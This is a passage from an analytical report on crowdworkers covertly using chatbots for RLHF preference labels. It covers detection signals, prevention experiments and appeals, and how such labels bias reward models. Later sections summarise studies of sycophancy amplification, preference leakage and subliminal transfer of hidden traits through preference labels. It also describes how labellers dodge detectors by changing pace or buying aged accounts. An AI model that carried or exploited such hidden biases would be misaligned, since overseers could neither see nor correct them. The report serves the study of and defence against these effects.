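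Interviews with two people who agreed to talk to a journalist can't show how common this is. But if Alice is right, reviewers mostly catch people who made no effort to hide, which makes dismissals a poor measure of the problem. A requester who studied only confirmed cases would learn to recognise mainly careless delegators.

Bob's evidence came from Hubstaff, a program that takes screenshots of workers' desktops at random intervals. If a chatbot is visible for a tenth of the working time, 20 random screenshots have an 88% chance of showing it at least once. Screenshots are much more direct evidence than dashes or speed, but they miss chatbot use on a phone, and a screenshot of a chatbot doesn't show whether the worker asked it for a verdict or for the meaning of a word.

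Screenshots also record whatever else is on the screen. According to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), a breach at a third party exposed contractors' computer screenshots and biometric data, and Mercor faces at least seven class-action lawsuits. The plaintiffs object to the monitoring as well as the breach.

### Which signals are cheap to change

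Fake reviewers have faced filters for much longer than labellers have. The near-copies that Jindal and Liu found on Amazon were barely disguised. The fake reviews that Mukherjee and colleagues later studied on Yelp used ordinary vocabulary, but most of the accounts behind them still posted in bulk. One possible explanation is that spammers vary their wording because it is easy, but keep posting in bulk because that is how they earn money.

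The evidence is indirect, though, because the two studies cover different sites and the Yelp data classify only the accounts that the filter caught as spammers. Spammers who had learned to post slowly would count as genuine reviewers, so the comparison probably understates how much spammers had adapted.

Some ways of getting past a filter cost more. On Amazon, sellers have refunded customers who bought a product and praised it, so that the fake review came with a real purchase. If a filter is more likely to flag reviews from new accounts, as Yelp's appears to be, an old account becomes worth paying for. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market that includes accounts on the labelling platforms Outlier, CrowdGen and Prolific, where the buyer gets a history that someone else built up.

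Signals that a preference label was written by AI can be ranked roughly by how much a labeller who delegates the work to AI would have to give up to change them. This ranking is an inference, since no published study seems to have measured it.

| Signal | Cost of changing it |
| --- | --- |
| Wording of written reasons | Almost none |
| Pace | Waiting, which removes much of the gain if the requester pays per item |
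| Account history | Months of work, or the price of an account |
| Informative disagreement with the model | Reading and judging the answers |

Labellers can easily fake a normal pace, but doing so can cost them money. A labeller who used to take three minutes per item and now takes 40 seconds can handle more than four times as many. If the requester compares each labeller's current speed with their past speed, that labeller has to slow down again to avoid notice. They still avoid the reading, but they no longer earn more.

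Peer prediction with reference labels rewards informative disagreement, which means departing from the chatbot's choice on the items where other people also depart from it. If a copier overrides the chatbot on a random fifth of the items, those overrides are unrelated to other labellers' choices, so the copier's expected score in the previous section's worked example would stay at zero. FRAUDAR has a similar property, since cover reviews don't make a fraudulent block less dense. To disagree with the chatbot on the same items as other people, a labeller normally has to form an opinion about the answers, which is what the requester is paying for.

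As described earlier, that protection is incomplete because labellers who blend their own view with a model's can score higher than honest ones, and a careful person with rare tastes can score low.

### Asking people not to use AI

A requester can also try to prevent AI use. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tested this on Prolific in July 2023. They first asked workers to summarise medical abstracts, without mentioning AI, and estimated that about a third used it. They then gave the same task to 720 other people, randomly assigned to nine conditions.

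The conditions combined three variations in what workers were told about AI with three ways of presenting the abstract, which varied how easily they could copy it. Some workers read nothing about AI, some were asked indirectly to avoid it by using their own words, and some were asked directly not to use language models. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

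The researchers measured AI use in three ways. They used a classifier similar to the one in the Mechanical Turk experiment to estimate the probability of AI use for each summary, and averaged the estimates. They asked the workers afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT. They also counted two clear signs of AI use, which were completion times too short to be feasible and leftovers from ChatGPT's web page in the pasted text.

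| Request | Hurdle | Classifier | Admitted | Clear signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| None | Image | 21.5% | 10.4% | 2.6% |
| None | No pasting | 24.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Indirect | None | 28.5% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| Indirect | Image | 19.8% | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| Indirect | No pasting | 19.3% | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| Direct | None | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Direct | Image | 15.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
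| Direct | No pasting | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

By the classifier's estimate, a direct request combined with either hurdle cut AI use by a little over 40%. Across all conditions, the indirect request had no significant effect on this measure. Each condition had only about 80 people, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

The three measures of AI use disagree. A direct request without a hurdle reduced admissions from 15.8% to 3.0%, but the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The request may have discouraged people from admitting AI use more than from using it. When the page also blocked pasting, no workers showed clear signs of AI use, but 9.1% of them said they had used ChatGPT. Only 11 of the 31 people in the whole experiment who showed clear signs admitted using AI, so self-reports are unreliable too.

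Prevention can therefore make detection harder, as Veselovsky and colleagues warn. Blocking copying removes one signal, and the published version of their paper, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), adds that speed stops being a useful signal too. Workers who admitted to AI use took 22% less time overall, but with a hurdle in place, suspected AI users were not significantly faster or slower than the rest.

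Workers who had read the direct request also submitted lower-quality summaries, which kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords. Summaries that the classifier labelled AI-written kept more of them than the human ones did. A requester who judged work only by that measure would have preferred the AI users. Knowing about studies that track AI use made no significant difference to whether people used it.

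These results come from one short writing task, using the chatbots of 2023, and labelling differs in several ways. An image is hardly an obstacle to a chatbot that can read images. But Prolific participants did one task for a stranger, while a labeller with months of steady work has more to lose from breaking a ban. A direct ban takes almost no effort to write, so it seems worth having even if its effect on labellers is unknown.

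Successful prevention also makes a flag less likely to be correct. If it reduced the share of delegators in the earlier example from 10% to 5.7%, a detector that catches 80% of delegators and wrongly flags 5% of honest people would flag about 460 delegators and 470 honest people. The labels would be better, but just over half of the people flagged would be honest.

### Secrecy and appeals

Some evidence supports the rule that reviewers must not explain their suspicions. In the survey study by Zhang and colleagues, the agent that always escaped detection had designers who knew the tests fully. Alice's account suggests that ordinary workers also learn which signs to remove.

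Secrecy harms the honest people in the table of flags. A labeller who is told only that there is a problem with the "authenticity" of their work can't explain that they dictate their reasons, or that a burst of fast work came from an easy batch. The requester then doesn't learn of the mistake and can't correct the detector, and reviewers who hear no objections may come to believe they make no errors.

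Complaints about unexplained removals extend beyond AI use. Briefly's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting, describes five contractors on OpenAI projects whose accounts the data company Handshake AI suspended without warning. The company cited contract violations that included discrepancies in credentials, work from outside the United States, and task times three to four times the benchmark. According to *Locked Out of Work and Left Unpaid*, a law firm's account of the dispute, the contractors discovered the suspensions when they tried to continue working. Very slow work was a warning sign here, whereas very fast work was one in Cox's case, so a labeller who doesn't know the expected range can get into trouble for working too fast or too slowly. Breaking Even This Week's *Breaking Even April 15* (2026),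 a newsletter based on Reddit posts and therefore weaker evidence, reports that Outlier workers received emails saying only that they had been "removed for quality reasons".

An appeal can work as a second test. If all 1,250 people flagged in the first example appeal, and the reviewers clear 80% of the honest people and 20% of the delegators, the dismissals fall to 640 delegators and 90 honest people. The share of dismissals that are correct rises from 64% to 88%, but 160 delegators return to work. These rates are invented, and the gain depends on the appeal using new evidence. A reviewer who looks at the same dashes and completion times will mostly repeat the first reviewer's mistakes.

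New evidence could come from the labeller's explanation or from watching them judge new items. Good judgments in such a session would be weak evidence that they did the earlier work themselves, because a person who delegates to save effort may still be able to judge answers well. The session is more useful for checking whether the labeller's normal pace and writing style match their earlier work. Comparing choice patterns would take far too many labels.

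How much a requester can safely disclose depends on the signal. If workers are told that certain punctuation looks suspicious, that sign becomes worthless within days. It is safer to tell them that the requester measures whether their choices add information beyond a chatbot's, because they can do little to exploit this without judging the answers, as long as the reference model stays secret. The signals that most need secrecy are therefore largely those that workers can easily change, and wording and pace also have many innocent explanations. It would be reasonable to use such signals only to decide whom to examine more closely, and to base dismissals on evidence the requester is willing to show the labeller. When labellers submit only their choices, that standard would often prevent the requester from dismissing anyone, even with good grounds for suspicion.

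In that situation the requester can still leave the doubtful labels out of the training data, pay for them, and assign the person less work. This costs more than dismissing the person without pay, and some delegators will profit from it. But it lets the requester decide whether to use the data, for which a probability of 64% may be enough, separately from whether to pay the person. The Handshake contractors say the company withheld thousands of dollars for work they had already done.

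## What undetected AI labels do to a reward model

None of the detectors described so far would find every AI-written label, so some will stay in the training data. Many of these will do no damage to the reward model, because the chatbot picked the answer that the labeller would have picked anyway. The damage comes from items on which the chatbot and people differ, and its size depends on whether those differences cancel out.

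### Random errors and shared biases

Suppose that two answers are alike except that one is more accurate, and that for people this is worth a reward difference of 1.0. In the Bradley-Terry model, people then choose the accurate answer 73.1% of the time. If 20% of the labels come from workers who choose at random, the accurate answer wins less often:

$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.685$$

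A reward model trained on many such labels learns from this rate a reward difference of $\ln(0.685/0.315)$, or 0.78. The accurate answer still gets the higher reward, but by a smaller margin. Random labels shrink every reward difference this way but never reverse the order of two answers.

Now suppose that people don't care about length, and that 20% of the labels come from a chatbot that favours longer answers by 1.0. The longer answer wins more than half of the comparisons:

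$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.731 = 0.546$$

This gives longer answers a bonus of 0.19, although no honest labeller wanted one. Collecting more labels doesn't remove the bonus, because it reduces only the random error in the estimate. That error is about 0.20 with 100 comparisons, which is large enough to hide the bonus, and 0.02 with 10,000, when the estimate settles close to 0.19.

Training a chatbot with these rewards can magnify the effect of the length bonus. Developers usually penalize the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, show that at the ideal optimum a reward bonus of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, a bonus of 0.19 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.2.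 With $\lambda = 0.1$, it multiplies them by more than 6. A developer who notices that random labels have shrunk the rewards can compensate by weakening the penalty, but that would also strengthen the effect of any length bonus.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis about labellers under stress, with illustrative numbers, but their algebra applies to any bias that a fraction of the labels share. Correlation also reduces the number of independent opinions, as with the nine language models described earlier. In their example, 1,000 workers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, are equivalent to only about 48 independent workers.

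*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which labellers tend to favour answers that agree with the user. A reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers can arise only from pairs that contain one of each. By the same logic, a chatbot's bias towards longer answers has no effect when both answers are the same length, so the damage depends on which pairs the requester sends out as well as on who labels them.

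A strong bias is at least easier to detect. By the method used earlier for choices of the longer answer, a labeller who delegates everything to the chatbot in this example would reach odds of 100 to 1 after about 42 labels on average. If the chatbot chose the longer answer only 55% of the time, that would take about 920 labels. But a reward model trained on 100,000 such comparisons, 20% of them AI-written, would learn a bonus of 0.04, about six times the random error. The reward model pools everybody's labels, whereas a detector has to judge people one at a time, so the model can learn biases that are too weak to identify any single labeller, though these biases are also small.

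### Swapped labels in trained reward models

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how bad labels affect reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in part of a public dataset. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between the two answers for a small model (86 million parameters), while a larger one (2 billion) needed 33%. The Bradley-Terry calculation predicts 25% for small reward differences. A random label is right half the time, so making 20% of labels random corresponds to swapping 10%.

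Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual quality check, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped. With 50% swapped, which leaves no information about preferences, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, although the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising as the number of answers grew. Its scores also became more closely related to length, with the correlation rising from 0.16 to 0.39. Random errors may therefore be more harmful in a neural network than in the simple calculation, because they leave more room for superficial features to affect the scores.

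The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the clearest reward differences or those with the smallest. In the smaller model, swapping labels on the close pairs reversed 40% of the reward model's preferences, compared with 23% for the clear pairs. Chatbots seem to differ from people mostly on items that also divide people, as Nakamura and colleagues found in text classification, so AI-written labels may be wrong where errors do the most damage. But the same number of AI-written labels should do less damage than Wu's swaps, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group and a chatbot would disagree with people on only some close pairs.

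### When people see a model's suggestion

These calculations assume that either a person or a chatbot made each choice. With AI-assisted labels, both can influence the choice, and the best evidence on such labels comes from a related task. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 Prolific workers made over 7,000 annotations. The workers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. In the main part, five people tagged each of 200 excerpts. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's tags as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted.

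Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without the suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain the difference. With the suggestions, they failed comprehension checks about as often as before and felt more confident, but their tags became much more like the model's. The overlap between GPT-4's tags and those chosen by a majority of the five people rose from 40% to 81–87%. For tags that all five chose, it rose from 8% to as much as 38%. The number of excerpts tagged as describing people who based their vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19.

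The suggestions also inflated the model's measured accuracy. The same GPT-4 tags had an F1 score of 0.47 when judged against the unassisted majority and 0.79 when judged against people who had seen them. A reward model's measured accuracy can be inflated in the same way if AI-written labels are in both its training data and its held-out test data, because learning the bias in those labels helps it match the test labels. In the length example, a reward model that always favours the longer answer matches 54.6% of the labels on pairs that differ only in length, while one that ignores length matches 50%.

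Tagging tasks have many plausible answers, so workers may defer to a chatbot more readily on them than when choosing between two answers. If preference labellers behave similarly, many assisted labels will match the chatbot's choices, and a detector that uses only choices can't distinguish them from AI-written ones. Speed won't distinguish assisted labellers from unassisted ones either.

Whether a label is AI-assisted or AI-written makes no difference to the reward model. If a requester allowed AI suggestions and every labeller followed them half the time, the length bonus would be 0.47, compared with 0.19 when 20% of the labels are AI-written. Permitted assistance could therefore distort the data more than a minority of cheaters. A requester concerned about data quality should measure how much suggestions change people's choices, for example by withholding AI help from a randomly selected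 group, as Schroeder and colleagues did. The distinction matters more for deciding whether a labeller broke the rules, and making it requires evidence of whether the labeller read the answers.

Asking labellers to explain their choices would provide little of that evidence. Wu also had 50 people compare AI answers and justify their choices, but in 200 cases the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed 91% of these swaps, and the justifications they then gave were similar to genuine ones in length and timing. Labellers could presumably also justify choices that a chatbot made for them.

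### Treating bad labels as outliers

Instead of finding bad labels and removing them, a requester can try to make training less sensitive to them. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every label $i$ its own correction $\delta_i$ in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) + \delta_i\big)$$

If a label contradicts everything else in the data, a large $\delta_i$ can account for it without changing the rewards. The training loss includes a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$ for each correction (this $\lambda$ is different from the one above) so that corrections don't account for every label. Most corrections then stay at zero.

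The corrections cap a contradictory label's pull on the reward difference at $\lambda$ instead of 1. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the cap takes effect only when the model favours the rejected answer by more than 1.39. The method outperformed standard training on three simulated robot tasks with several kinds of artificial error. A version for language models also did better on dialogue and summaries, as judged by Claude 3.

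Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method can recover the true rewards if bad labels are sparse, meaning that their number grows more slowly than the dataset. That assumption fits occasional slips, or a contractor who deliberately picks the worst answer now and then, but not AI-written labels. If a chatbot writes a fixed 20% of the labels, the number of AI-written labels grows in proportion to the dataset, and part of the error bound never shrinks. The guarantee then no longer applies, though the method may still work.

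The length example suggests that the method would fail. With a learned bonus of 0.19 for length, choosing the longer answer doesn't contradict the reward model, and choosing the shorter one contradicts it by only 0.19, far below the 1.39 at which the corrections begin. The method would leave every label unchanged. If many more labels came from a chatbot with a much stronger bias, the labels that stood out would be the honest choices of shorter answers, and the corrections would weaken those.

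Other corrections assume random errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. It supposes that every label has the same chance $\epsilon$ of being reversed and subtracts the expected effect of the reversals. In terms of the observed rate $\tilde p$ at which one answer wins, this amounts to

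$$p = \frac{\tilde p - \epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

If 20% of the labels are random, $\epsilon$ is 10%, and the formula corrects 68.5% to 73.1%, which restores the true difference of 1.0. In the length example, the same correction raises 54.6% to 55.8%, which increases the unwanted bonus from 0.19 to 0.23.

More flexible methods estimate how likely different kinds of label are to be wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that such estimates can be brittle in reward modelling, because the error pattern is hard to identify from the data. AI-written labels clearly have this problem, since the choices alone can't show whether 54.6% reflects a few chatbot users with a strong preference for length or many with a weak one. To distinguish the two, the requester needs some labels that certainly came from people.

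### Removing inconsistent labellers

Another common remedy is to drop people whose judgments are erratic. As noted earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues found that this flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They used the dataset described in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, mostly borderline cases, from 0 to 100.

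To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they would vary within random groups of that person's ratings. They then repeatedly drew five people at random and took their majority verdict. Compared with draws from everyone, removing the less consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%), and removing the more consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.7% seems to combine both comparisons (28 of 150).

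The consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average, so filtering by consistency would have made the data stricter as well as less noisy. The consistency measure may contribute to this difference, because PluriHarms includes milder and more serious prompts on similar subjects. A person who carefully distinguishes between them can look more inconsistent than one who condemns them all.

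Some annotators really are inconsistent. In the PRISM dataset, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. But a strict consistency filter would remove ordinary people along with careless ones, because the median PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the near-identical pairs they rated.

A chatbot is likely to pass such a filter, because it tends to repeat its verdicts more reliably than people do. Suppose 20% of labellers delegate all their labelling to a chatbot, and all of them fall in the more consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would double their share to 40% and raise the length bonus from 0.19 to 0.37. No published study seems to have tested this on AI-written labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter improves reward models.

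Filtering annotators by how often they agree with others removes people with rare tastes and keeps people who copy a chatbot's popular choices. Testing whether annotators repeat their own answers would keep people whose unusual tastes are stable. Li, Mire and colleagues found that disagreement about harm is partly systematic and that traits such as education and experience of online abuse predict people's ratings, so an agreement filter can remove real differences in outlook. Requesters who want broad representation therefore have reason not to use one against AI-written labels.

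### Developers who use AI labels on purpose

Undetected AI labelling may not need preventing, since developers openly train models on AI feedback. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for example, used labels verified by people to guide further labelling by language models. On some tasks, such as text classification of the kind Nakamura and colleagues studied, crowdworkers who secretly used a strong model might give the requester better labels than they would have produced themselves.

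That argument is strongest where an answer can be checked, as in mathematics or programming, and weaker where the requester wants to know what people like. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* names preference labelling and toxicity detection as tasks for which human judgment is still the gold standard. Agreement with an average person is also a poor measure of success if the project is meant to find out how people differ.

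Using AI labels openly also lets developers choose the model and the prompt, and account for the model's biases. *ABC-Align* (2026), a method for training on AI labels while controlling their bias, includes a simulation in which the AI teacher's rewards differ from people's consistently in one direction. Developers can measure this kind of bias by comparing AI and human labels on the same items. If workers have submitted AI labels as their own, the supposedly human labels may contain the same bias, which would lead developers to underestimate it.

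Undisclosed AI use causes a similar problem when an AI model judges the trained model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each write answers to 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set. When GPT-4o and Gemini then judged the two copies, each favoured the one trained on its own answers. The average preference leakage score was 23.6%. If the two copies were equally good, each would win about 62% of comparisons under the judge that wrote its training answers and 38% under the other. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 the score was close to zero, so the effect depends on the models used.

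Preference labels caused much less leakage than written answers. When the AI models supplied only labels for DPO training, the leakage score fell to 5.2%, or win rates of roughly 53% and 47%. That figure comes from one pair of models and two benchmarks. For written answers, leakage grew with the share of AI data, with no clear safe threshold, and was worst on subjective questions. Developers who know which model produced their labels can choose an unrelated judge, but if labellers secretly used a chatbot, developers may unknowingly choose a related model.

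Labels may also carry traits unrelated to the answers being compared. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) told one copy of a small model that it loved a certain animal, then had it judge number sequences written by another copy. Training the second copy on the resulting labels shifted its preference toward that animal, although the effect was uneven across animals. They calculated the judge's preferences from its internal probabilities, which give a much cleaner signal than a worker gets by asking a chatbot which answer is better.

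Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found similar transfer through a judge's scores in 17 of 48 small-model set-ups. They detected only slight effects, and none when the judge came from a different model family. This is probably a minor risk for most requesters. It is more relevant to a company whose labellers consult its own chatbot, because the judge and the model in training may then be closely related.

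Undisclosed AI labels therefore do the most harm when the requester is trying to learn people's tastes or uses the labels to test AI systems. If a strong chatbot correctly judges which of two proofs is valid, its label may not make the reward model any worse. The main problem in that case is that the requester paid for a person's judgment and recorded the wrong source.

When the origin does matter, identifying and removing the 20% of labels that came from a chatbot would eliminate the length bonus and increase the random error by only 12%. Imperfect detection would also help. A detector that finds 80% of the AI-written labels and discards 5% of the honest ones would cut the bonus from 0.19 to 0.05. One that finds only 43%, the rate estimated earlier for peer prediction with reference labels, would still cut it to 0.12. These figures assume that the discarded honest labels are typical. If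 they come mostly from people with unusual tastes, discarding them will introduce a new bias.
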